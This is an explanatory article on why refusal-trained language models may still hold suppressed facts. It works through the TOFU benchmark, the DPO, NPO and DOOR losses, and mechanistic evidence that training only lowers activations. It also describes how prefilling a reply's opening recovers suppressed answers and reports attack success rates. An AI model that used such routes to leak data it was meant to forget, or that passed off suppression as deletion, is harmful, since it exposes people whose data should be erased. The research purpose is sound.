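# Why language models trained to refuse can still hold the information they refuse to give

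## What it means for a model to refuse and what it means to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Much of the interest in it comes from Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has given people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that it is still unclear whether this right covers models trained on the data. Copyright disputes and worries about hazardous knowledge have added to the interest.

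A common way to keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from stating a fact about someone is to train them to reply "I can't discuss that". This training may not remove the fact from the model. If the fact is still there, a differently worded question or a little further training might bring it back.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

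p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is a fictitious author from a research dataset, and his invented biography gives Kuwait City as his birthplace. Suppose a model has reached the words "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in" and has only three possible next tokens, with made-up logits of 5 for "Kuwait", 2 for "Cairo" and 1 for "Paris". Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, so the model will nearly always write "Kuwait".

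The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. These products get very small, so researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A higher value means a less likely answer. A value of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37 per cent, and a value of 10 to about one in 22,000.

A model calculates its logits using adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. No single weight holds "Kuwait City", and Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find a piece of information in the weights and delete it like a row in a database.

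Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a small collection of examples. For a question q and an answer a of |a| tokens, the usual loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens:

ℓ(q, a) = (1/|a|) · Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Lowering it makes that particular answer more probable after that particular question.

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. To train a refusal, a developer can use the question about Basil's birthplace as the prompt, "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true sentence as the rejected one. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) drew the preferred answer from a pool of 100 refusal templates so that the model would not learn a single wording. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely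 relative to the rejected one, while negative preference optimisation (NPO) only makes the rejected answer less likely, without using a preferred one.

### The model that never saw the data

The facts or texts that a model should lose make up the forget set, and those it should keep make up the retain set. The usual standard for real forgetting is a retain-only model, which developers train without the forget set. By this standard, unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like the retain-only one.

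Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers use the word "unlearning" far too loosely, set out the definition with some care. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned model to follow the same probability distribution as models trained on the retain set alone. Since that is rarely attainable at scale, most work settles for an approximate version:

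Dist(unlearned models, retain-only models) ≤ τ

One can choose the tolerance τ and how to measure distance, comparing either weights or only behaviour on some set of prompts. The right-hand term of the comparison stays fixed whatever the choice.

The comparison with the retain-only model is needed because asking where Basil comes from can't show whether the model has forgotten him. One reason is his surname. "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model with no record of him could reasonably guess Kuwait City. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that anything from the forget set remains, and driving its probability to zero would put it below the retain-only model's. The comparison separates what the forget set taught from what a model could work out anyway. Yoon and colleagues make the general point that lower scores on forgotten questions are not always better, because a blanket refusal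 can minimize those scores while moving the model away from the retain-only model.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) prints six replies from a retain-only model to questions about Basil, and none is a refusal. Asked about awards, the model credits him with a "Golden Booker Award" for magical realism, but the dataset gives him the Prix Goncourt. Asked about his parents, it says his father is a makeup artist and his mother a meteorologist, but the dataset says they are a florist and a game developer. A language model that doesn't know an answer guesses fluently, at least when nobody has trained it to admit ignorance.

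*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a question about the profession of another invented author's father. Three retain-only models, trained from different random starting points, assigned the reply "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" negative log-likelihoods of 1.9, 0.9 and 1.7, or probabilities of roughly 15, 41 and 18 per cent. A model trained with DPO assigned the same reply 20.6, or about one in 900 million. Its likeliest replies included "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", at 9.9, but a retain-only model assigned that sentence 72. A model without the data is therefore extremely unlikely to produce this refusal, so the refusal counts as a deviation by the retain-only standard.

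Retraining a frontier model to check each deletion is too expensive to be practical. Yoon and colleagues concede this and ask only that researchers name the stand-in they use. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when describing retraining because it targets only information that is directly observable in the training data. Unwanted information that the model learns indirectly from the remaining data may still be in its weights or appear in its outputs. They also note that somebody has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Someone who wants to remove Spiderman from an image model can delete every copyrighted picture of the character and still have to decide whether to delete photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Even if the forget set is deleted perfectly, the model will retain any fact that also appears in the retain set.

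Invented answers are another problem, because a confident false biography may be worse for the person concerned than "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues reply that what a product should output is a policy choice, separate from whether the deleted data left a trace. That seems right, but it means a developer could meet the retain-only standard in full and still have good reason to train the model to refuse.

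### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called unlearning. Targeted removal is meant to eliminate the effect of training data on the model itself, while targeted suppression is meant to limit the model's outputs, even though the information may still be in the weights. In their account, the only straightforward way to achieve removal is to leave the data out and train a new model. Most unlearning methods for language models use suppression.

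A fact that a model has been trained to suppress may remain in its weights and surface later. Removing information also doesn't guarantee that the model will never output it. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still produce that number, because it has seen many others and can combine digits. For most purposes in this field, a useful test of removal is whether the information is no longer recoverable from the weights, which is stricter than asking whether the developers left the data out.

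A model can refuse a question whether or not it holds the answer. Suppose one model learned Basil's biography and was then trained to refuse questions about it, while a second never saw the biography and was trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar authors. Both give the same reply to the same question, so nobody can tell from the reply which model wrote it. Researchers also identify refusals by their wording. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses a detector that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer", single words such as "sorry" and "unclear", and a "No" at the start of a sentence. A detector of this kind can't determine whether the model holds the information.

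The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what their designers intend. It classes refusal training as suppression, even though refusal training may update every weight in the model. It classes gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its ordinary training loss on the forget set, as removal. But the survey also collects evidence that gradient ascent often only suppresses the information. So removal requires changing the weights, but a change in the weights doesn't show that the information has been removed.

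Yoon and colleagues grant that non-disclosure is often enough when the only aim is to control what users see. It is not enough when the obligation concerns the data's influence on the model, or when the protection has to survive later changes to the weights. Suppression is less risky for a company that serves a model through its own website than for one that publishes the weights for anyone to fine-tune.

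### TOFU and the author from Kuwait City

This is hard to test on real people because nobody can be sure how many documents in a web-scale training set mention a given person, or confidently build the matching retain-only model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented people. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors.

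GPT-4 wrote the biographies. The first attempt used a generic prompt and produced oddly similar results. Many of the authors had birthdays in August and birth years around 1975, and their books had "tides", "shadows" and "whispers" in the titles. Maini and colleagues then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance, which made the set more varied and less likely to reflect GPT-4's own tendencies.

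Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, after which it answers most questions about them. For Llama-2-7B, the overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.98 after five passes through the data. The researchers then try to make the model forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the set. This amounts to 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 40, 200 or 400 question-and-answer pairs, according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same splits on a newer Llama model. The remaining authors form the retain set. Researchers use two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general world facts, to check whether the forgetting has damaged anything else.

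Because the authors are invented, the fine-tuning data is the only place where these facts exist. Leaving an author out of the fine-tuning removes every source, so the ambiguity about facts that survive elsewhere largely disappears. Producing the retain-only model also takes little compute, because researchers fine-tune the same base model on the other authors and need not repeat the original training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for the field.

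TOFU's clean design limits what it can show. Maini and colleagues modeled it on the case of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, so it has little bearing on people who appear in thousands of documents. It tests whether a model can forget everything about an author, but never whether it can forget one fact and keep the rest. It also gives researchers the exact forget set and retain set, whereas a company with a real deletion request must first find the relevant data. *LUME*, which introduced a later benchmark, objects that TOFU contains no personally identifiable information, although removing such information is an important practical use of unlearning. Some of TOFU's entries also contain nothing to forget. For one author, the "true" answer about forthcoming books is that no public information exists, so a refusal would come close to repeating the training data.

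Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti belongs to the smallest forget set. *Oblivionis* (2025) reproduces the pair about his birthplace, whose answer is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." Another question in the dataset, which appears in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), gives the city and a birth date in 1956 and asks for the author's full name.

### Three ways to stop the answer

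A developer who wants the model to stop naming Kuwait City can train it to refuse. Fine-tuning on preference pairs, or on the old questions with "I don't know" as the answer, changes the weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. The training never compares the result with a retain-only model.

Another option is to intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. In the made-up example above, software could set the logit of "Kuwait" to minus infinity. Softmax then gives "Cairo" 73 per cent and "Paris" 27, because the blocked token's share goes to the others in proportion to what they already had. This is harmless when the runner-up is wrong. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* derives the same redistribution for training that pushes down a single token, and notes that if the runner-up is a synonym, the model still reveals the fact in a different word.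 Filters on the user's question or the finished reply also leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without any of these measures.

The remaining approach is to change what the model has stored, by reversing the training on Basil's 20 pairs, overwriting his birthplace with another, or training again without him. It is hard to tell from one reply whether this has worked. In *Oblivionis*, a model gave Basil's birthplace after NPO training as "Al-Qadisiyah, Kuwait", which has the right country but the wrong city. Half the fact may have survived the training, or the model may have inferred the country from his surname, as a retain-only model might. Distinguishing these explanations requires asking a retain-only model the same question.

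## How preference optimisation trains a refusal

Most refusal training for unlearning uses DPO or a close variant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed the algorithm in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to make models write answers people prefer in tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, not to make them forget. Maini and colleagues adapted it to refusals for TOFU.

### The loss, term by term

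DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to turn their verdicts into a numerical reward, and the language model trains to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. It maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible p for a given reward has a known form, for a question q and an answer a:

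p(a|q) = p_ref(a|q) · exp(reward(q, a) / β) / Z(q)

Z(q) scales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and nobody can compute it cheaply. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

reward(q, a) = β · log[p(a|q) / p_ref(a|q)] + β · log Z(q)

The usual statistical model of choice between two options, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(q) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the separate reward model is no longer necessary. With a refusal r as the preferred answer and the true fact f as the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

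L_DPO = −log σ(β · m)

m = log[p(r|q) / p_ref(r|q)] − log[p(f|q) / p_ref(f|q)]

The margin m is the difference between two terms. The first measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the refusal has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the fact. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ(βm) acts as the probability that the model ranks the two answers as the developer did. At the start, p equals p_ref, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

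Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises or lowers the loss fastest. For DPO it is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇log p(r|q) − ∇log p(f|q)]

Each step therefore makes the refusal more likely and the fact less likely, by an amount that depends on the weight σ(−βm). This weight is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate. Developers who use DPO for unlearning usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, to keep the model from losing other knowledge.

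Refusal training does not quite fit the usual setup for preference optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues drew both answers from the reference model where they could, and otherwise first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers. In refusal training, the reference model holds the fact and almost never refuses, so it would rarely produce the preferred answer.

### One pair before and after training

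Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, a model answers the question about Basil's birthplace with the true sentence 80 per cent of the time and with "I don't know" 0.1 per cent of the time. After training, it says "I don't know" 90 per cent of the time and gives the true sentence 5 per cent of the time. These numbers are made up, and a real run would change the probabilities in many small steps.

log(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 6.80

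log(0.05 / 0.8) ≈ −2.77

m ≈ 6.80 + 2.77 ≈ 9.6

Multiplying m by β gives about 0.96. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.32, and the weight σ(−βm) falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, so the training now pushes on this pair a little more than half as hard as it did at first.

About 70 per cent of the margin comes from the refusal becoming more likely, but the loss would be the same if the whole margin came from the true sentence becoming less likely. The refusal became 900 times more likely and the true sentence 16 times less likely, a combined factor of 14,400. A model that still refused 0.1 per cent of the time, but had cut the probability of the true sentence by a factor of 14,400 to about 0.006 per cent, would have the same margin, even though it would almost never refuse. DPO rewards a change in the ratio between the probabilities of two particular strings of text, and many different models can produce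 the same ratio.

### How the loss can fall while the fact stays

Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, one can split the answer anywhere:

p(f|q) = p(opening|q) · p(rest|q, opening)

If the opening, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", has a probability of 0.95, and the rest, "Kuwait City, Kuwait.", has a probability of 0.84 given that opening, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.80. If training cuts the opening to 0.01 and leaves the rest at 0.84, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.0084. This makes the answer 95 times less likely and adds about 4.6 to the margin, but the link between Basil and Kuwait City is unchanged. Anyone who can get the opening into the reply, for instance through an interface that lets users write its first words, will still see "Kuwait City" 84 per cent of the time.

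An even smaller change could produce the fall from 80 to 5 per cent in the earlier example. The probability of the opening only has to drop from 0.95 to about 0.06.

There is some reason to expect training to take this route, because "I don't know" and the true sentence differ from the first token. Raising the probability of "I" there lowers the probability of "Basil", since the probabilities have to sum to one. The refusal term does not directly affect what comes after "was born in", because no refusal in the training data contains those words. The term for the rejected answer does lower the probability of "Kuwait" at that point, and all the tokens share the same weights, so DPO may well weaken the association somewhat, though nothing in the loss requires it to.

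Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found a similar pattern in models they had trained to refuse dangerous requests. They compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the original model's at each position in the reply. DPO and NPO had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a safe answer a lower probability than the original model did. The same arithmetic applies to biographical facts, although the study covered dangerous instructions.

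### Why the push on the refusal fades

Zhao and colleagues also worked out from the gradient why DPO is poor at teaching refusals. They simplified by treating each answer as a single token with one logit z. Under softmax, the gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its own logit minus an average over the logits of all possible answers:

∇log p(r) = ∇z_r − average of ∇z over all answers

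The same average appears in ∇log p(f). DPO subtracts ∇log p(f) from ∇log p(r), so the average cancels and leaves ∇z_r − ∇z_f. Training pushes the refusal's logit up and the fact's logit down by equal amounts, and doesn't directly change the logit of any other answer.

Their first criticism is that the push on the refusal fades once the refusal has gained somewhat more than the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still unlikely. How soon this happens depends on β. In the worked example above, with a β of 0.1, the weight was still 0.28 at a margin of 9.6. With the β of 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments, the weight at the same margin is about 0.008, a sixtieth of its starting value, so training on that pair has practically stopped.

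The second complaint concerns the answers outside the pair. At the same starting point, the refusal has 0.1 per cent, the fact 80 per cent and everything else the model might say 19.9 per cent. If the refusal's logit rises and the fact's falls by equal amounts until the margin reaches 9.6 again, the refusal has 37 per cent, the fact 2 per cent and everything else 61 per cent. The loss is the same as for the model that refuses nine times in ten. "Everything else" includes wrong cities and other ways of saying Kuwait City. In a real network the answers share weights, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the updates might raise the logits of responses that never appeared in training.

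They call their remedy DOOR, for dual-objective optimisation for refusal. It separates the two jobs that DPO ties together:

L_DOOR = −log p(r | q, first k tokens of the harmful answer) + L_NPO

The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on a refusal, but the refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point. This teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In Basil's case, it would mean training the model to continue "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in" with "I don't know", whereas DPO's preferred answer doesn't directly train what the model says after those words. The second part is the NPO loss, which makes the harmful answer less likely.

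Here the weight on the refusal's log-probability is always 1, however unlikely the harmful answer has already become. The average over all answers no longer cancels out either, so training also lowers the logits of answers that aren't in the training examples. The net change to the logits still shrinks as the refusal's probability approaches 1, because the refusal then makes up almost all of the average. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to tokens that matter for turning back from a harmful answer, such as "cannot". It identifies these as the tokens that a preference-trained model makes much more likely than the reference model does.

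In the main test, an attacker wrote the first words of a harmful reply and let the model continue. This worked 55 per cent of the time on the original Llama-3-8B, 21 per cent after DPO, 5.5 per cent after DOOR and 3.4 per cent after W-DOOR. Plain fine-tuning on refusals that follow partial harmful answers, without the NPO term, lowered the rate to 7.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from teaching the model where to refuse, and little from the NPO term, which the paper calls unlearning. Against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, DOOR barely helped on this model, lowering the success rate from 52 to 49 per cent. These tests measure how well a model refuses. Zhao and colleagues had no retain-only model to compare with, and a model that refuses partway through a harmful answer may still hold the rest of the information.

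### Losses with no refusal in them

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived NPO by deleting the preferred answer from DPO's loss. What remains, after a change of scale, is

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[p(f|q) / p_ref(f|q)])

Their target was gradient ascent, which simply minimises log p(f|q). That quantity has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength long after the fact has become unlikely. Zhang and colleagues saw the model's general usefulness drop quickly to zero, after which it wrote gibberish. NPO's loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

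w = 2 · p(f|q)^β / (p(f|q)^β + p_ref(f|q)^β)

The weight starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the fact becomes much less likely than it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the weight is still about 0.86 when the fact's probability has fallen from 80 to 5 per cent, so the updates shrink only gradually. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the simplified setting of logistic regression, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

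Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the reference model in this formula. NPO pushes the probability of every answer down from its starting value, even if the model hardly knew the answer. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality, the benchmark's main measure, was higher for the longer half of the forgotten answers (0.81) than for the shorter half (0.58). Forget quality is the p-value of a test for whether the unlearned model and the retain-only model differ in how likely they make true answers relative to false ones. Researchers count anything above 0.05 as a success, although failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Fan and colleagues also point out that p equals p_ref at the start, so every weight is about 1 and the first pass through the data is close to plain gradient ascent.

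Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the length of the answer:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|f|) · log p(f|q) − γ)

The extra margin γ is normally 0. The expression −(1/|f|) · log p(f|q) is the average negative log-likelihood used as the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, so SimNPO increases that loss, and does so less strongly as the loss grows. Short answers get more weight per example, which matters when the secret is the name of a city.

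Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO on the 5 per cent TOFU split with Llama-2-7B. SimNPO's advantage may not carry over to other models. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the same split with Llama-3.1-8B and got 0.38 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO.

Both losses lower the probability of the fact without specifying a refusal to replace it, so the rest of the model determines which outputs become more likely. When Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss, the model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences of the familiar form but with the wrong details. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the details. By contrast, models trained with DPO or on "I don't know" answers tended to give such answers even to commonsense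 questions.

The literature often blurs this distinction. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes NPO and DPO together as methods that train a model to refuse. Cong and colleagues list NPO and SimNPO under refusal targets in their main text but under suppression in their appendix, where DPO is in the refusal group. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about 200 famous people, does separate preference optimisation from "rejection tuning". An NPO model may still end up refusing, especially if it is a chatbot whose earlier safety training made refusals a likely fallback. But a finding that facts leak from an NPO model, or that they don't, is by itself weak evidence about a model trained on "I don't know", because the two losses act on different outputs.

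### Other answers to prefer

Another option is to keep DPO's pair but replace the refusal with a better response. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) argue that a stock refusal is too far from anything the model would naturally say in reply to the question. Training the model to give one takes drastic changes to the weights, which can degrade its answers, and Maini and colleagues had already noticed that the objective was unstable. Mekala and colleagues see the opposite fault in NPO, which gives the model no guidance about what to say instead.

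Their method, AltPO, uses a plausible false answer. They show the model the question and the true answer and ask it to write a version with different facts. The loss is then DPO's, with the invented answer a in place of the refusal, plus a retain term:

L_AltPO = −(2/β) · log σ(β · log[p(a|q) / p_ref(a|q)] − β · log[p(f|q) / p_ref(f|q)]) + w · (retain loss)

Suppose the invented answer is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Muscat, Oman." It has the same opening as the true answer, so the opening's probability cancels in the margin, and changing the opening alone can't lower the loss. Training must instead change the model's choice between "Muscat" and "Kuwait City", which is the choice that reveals the association. This seems to be an advantage over a refusal, though the model might learn to write "Muscat" in this sentence and still be able to give Kuwait City in others.

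A model trained on one invented answer to a question repeats it with confidence, which can spread misinformation. Mekala and colleagues therefore sample several alternative answers per question, so that the model divides its probability among them. They suggest filtering out low-confidence answers when the model is in use.

AltPO was compared with NPO and with IdkPO, which is DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred reply. Besides forget quality, the comparison used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply about a forgotten author was sensible and consistent with the question. When the forget set was 10 per cent of TOFU, AltPO scored 0.86, IdkPO 0.65 and NPO 0.20, while a model trained only on the retained data scored 1.0. Some of the faulty replies were nonsense, and others changed the name of the author in the question. IdkPO got a perfect score when the forget set was only 1 per cent, so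 a refusal can be a coherent reply when there is little to forget.

Forget-quality results for refusal targets vary widely. On the 5 per cent split with Llama 2, Mekala and colleagues report 0.18 for IdkPO, which counts as a success. Fan and colleagues report about two in a billion for their refusal baseline. Cong and colleagues report less than 0.001 for DPO, and their model lost nearly all its usefulness. The recipes differed, and the retain loss or the length of training might account for some of the variation. A single number for "refusal training" on TOFU should therefore not carry much weight.

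Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, keep as much of the original answer as they can, because a reply often contains one sensitive fact in mostly harmless text and a refusal discards all of it. They count as sensitive only what the answer adds to the question, so an author's city is not sensitive if the question already names it.

The procedure first breaks the answer into small factual statements. A checking program, which may be another language model, then finds the smallest set of statements whose removal stops the disclosure, such that putting any one of them back would bring it back. The model writes a new answer from the statements that are left. Suppose an answer said that Basil's father was a florist and that his childhood made him attentive to detail. The new answer might mention the childhood and leave out the flowers. This counterfactual answer a⁺ is the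 preferred one and the original a⁻ is the rejected one:

L = −log σ(log p(a⁺ | q, M̃) − log p(a⁻ | q, M))

M is the full list of statements and M̃ is the edited list. The formula has no reference model, so a separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Masks focus the training on the words that carry the sensitive fact and on their replacements, which again keeps it from concentrating on the opening words.

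On the 10 per cent TOFU split, *Decouple to Forget* reports a forgetting rate of 0.89. On the retain set, the overlap between the model's replies and the reference answers was 0.83, against 0.55 for DPO. On KnowUnDo, a dataset of private information, the forgetting rate was 0.92, against 0.70 for DPO. The method requires two calls to an outside language model for every item to forget, and the sensitive text has to be shown to that model. The training target also reflects a policy about what to withhold, whereas a model trained only on the retain set would probably make up an answer if asked about the father's job.

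### When a refusal is the wrong target

That last point applies to every preferred answer in this section, except by luck. Cong and colleagues generalise it in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. A developer who trains toward a refusal, a flat distribution or a low probability for some answer is using a stand-in for what the model should do. The goal is to match p_R(a|q), the probabilities that a retain-only model would give. A refusal is the right target only where the retain-only model would itself refuse.

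On TOFU, models trained only on the retain set generally don't refuse questions about the people left out of their data, but invent details such as parents and prizes. A chatbot thoroughly trained to admit ignorance might well refuse, though. If Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had been left out of its data, it might answer that it has never heard of him, and "I don't know" would be close to the correct target.

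Cases are harder when the forget set and the retain set both support an answer. Cong and colleagues describe a dilemma about how much to suppress. Let S be the set of all answers that would reveal the forgotten fact, including paraphrases and partial disclosures, and let A be the set of answers whose total probability training reduces to at most α.

If A covers only part of S, the rest of S is free. Training against the exact sentence "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait" puts no limit on "He comes from the Kuwaiti capital". Widening A closes such gaps, but sooner or later A will include answers that a retain-only model would also give. Write ρ for the total probability that the retain-only model gives to A. Their Proposition 1 says that if α is smaller than ρ, then

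TV(p_R, p) ≥ ρ − α

KL(p_R ‖ p) ≥ ρ · log(ρ/α) + (1 − ρ) · log[(1 − ρ)/(1 − α)]

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers. A is one such set. The retain-only model gives it probability ρ and the suppressed model gives it at most α, so the largest gap is at least ρ − α, which proves the first line. The second line follows from grouping all answers into "in A" and "not in A". Grouping can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two grouped distributions is a lower bound on the divergence between the original ones.

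Suppose a retain-only model would guess Kuwait City 40 per cent of the time from the surname alone. If a developer trains another model to give every phrasing of that answer less than 1 per cent of the time, it will give the answer at least 39 percentage points less often than the retain-only model, whatever the training method.

Refusal training is an extreme case of broad suppression, because requiring a refusal at least 90 per cent of the time limits all other answers combined to 10 per cent. If the retain-only model would refuse 2 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.98, α is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.88. If it would refuse 95 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.05, which is less than α, so the bound places no constraint on the distance.

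The proposition covers only the broad half of the dilemma. The claim that narrow suppression leaks rests on what the objective leaves uncontrolled, and how much leaks depends on how training on one sentence generalises to its paraphrases. The broad half is close to true by definition, since it says that a model forced to differ from p_R on some set of answers differs from p_R. It is still useful because it shows that better optimisation can't fix a badly chosen target. It is a weaker objection when a developer only wants to keep the city out of the output, because a distance of 0.88 may then be the intended result.

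Cong and colleagues also tested for the dilemma in practice. They wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten and one retained TOFU author, put them to versions of a small Llama model, and scored the replies by their overlap with the true answers. For the retained author, the original model scored 0.255, a retain-only model 0.246, NPO 0.165 and SimNPO 0.251. For the forgotten author, the scores were 0.374, 0.282, 0.310 and 0.365. NPO had damaged the answers it should have kept, yet its replies about the forgotten author still overlapped with the true answers slightly more than the retain-only model's did. SimNPO had kept the retained answers but forgotten almost nothing. Their own method, EASE, which corrects the logits during generation, did better than both. They did not include DPO with a refusal, so the comparison supports the general dilemma but doesn't show how a refusal-trained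 model would handle a question that is half allowed.

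## What preference optimisation changes inside the network

A preference loss can fall while the link between Basil and Kuwait City survives. Researchers can't tell from the loss whether this happens in a real network, so they compare the model's internal calculations before and after training. Most of the detailed work on DPO concerns toxic language rather than facts.

### How a layer writes to the residual stream

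A language model is a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which travels up the stack while every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, for instance from Basil's name to the end of the question. A feed-forward part, also known as an MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling,

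x_next = x + A + M

Here x is the vector entering the layer, A is what attention adds and M is what the feed-forward part adds. M is itself a weighted sum:

M = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ

mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

Each vᵢ is a value vector, which is part of the weights and is the same for every text. Its multiplier mᵢ, the activation, depends on the text. The layer calculates it by taking the dot product of the incoming vector x with a key vector kᵢ, then applying the function g. The dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and g shrinks most negative results to almost nothing. A key vector, its value vector and the activation together make up a neuron. GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in each.

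After the last layer, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the residual stream and a vector for that token. A value vector that resembles the vector for "Kuwait" will therefore raise the logit of "Kuwait" whenever its neuron is active. Suppose the dot product of these two vectors is 2, and the value vector has no effect on the logit of "Cairo". With an activation of 1.5, the neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Kuwait", which makes "Kuwait" 20 times more likely relative to "Cairo". With an activation of 0.1, the same value vector adds only 0.2, which makes "Kuwait" 1.2 times more likely. Training could stop the model from saying "Kuwait" by changing the value vector, or by leaving it intact and changing how strongly the text activates its neuron.

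### Toxic vectors that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this difference in GPT-2 medium. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to recognise toxic comments. It correctly classified 94 per cent of comments not used in its training. They then selected the value vectors closest in direction to the probe and found that these mostly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors during generation cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

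The DPO training used 24,576 preference pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation came from GPT-2, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 steered toward toxic language with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but it became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

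Lee and colleagues found that preference optimisation barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The toxic value vectors were also practically unchanged, but their activations had dropped. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to an offset, a small shift in the residual stream that stops it from matching the key vectors that trigger toxic neurons.

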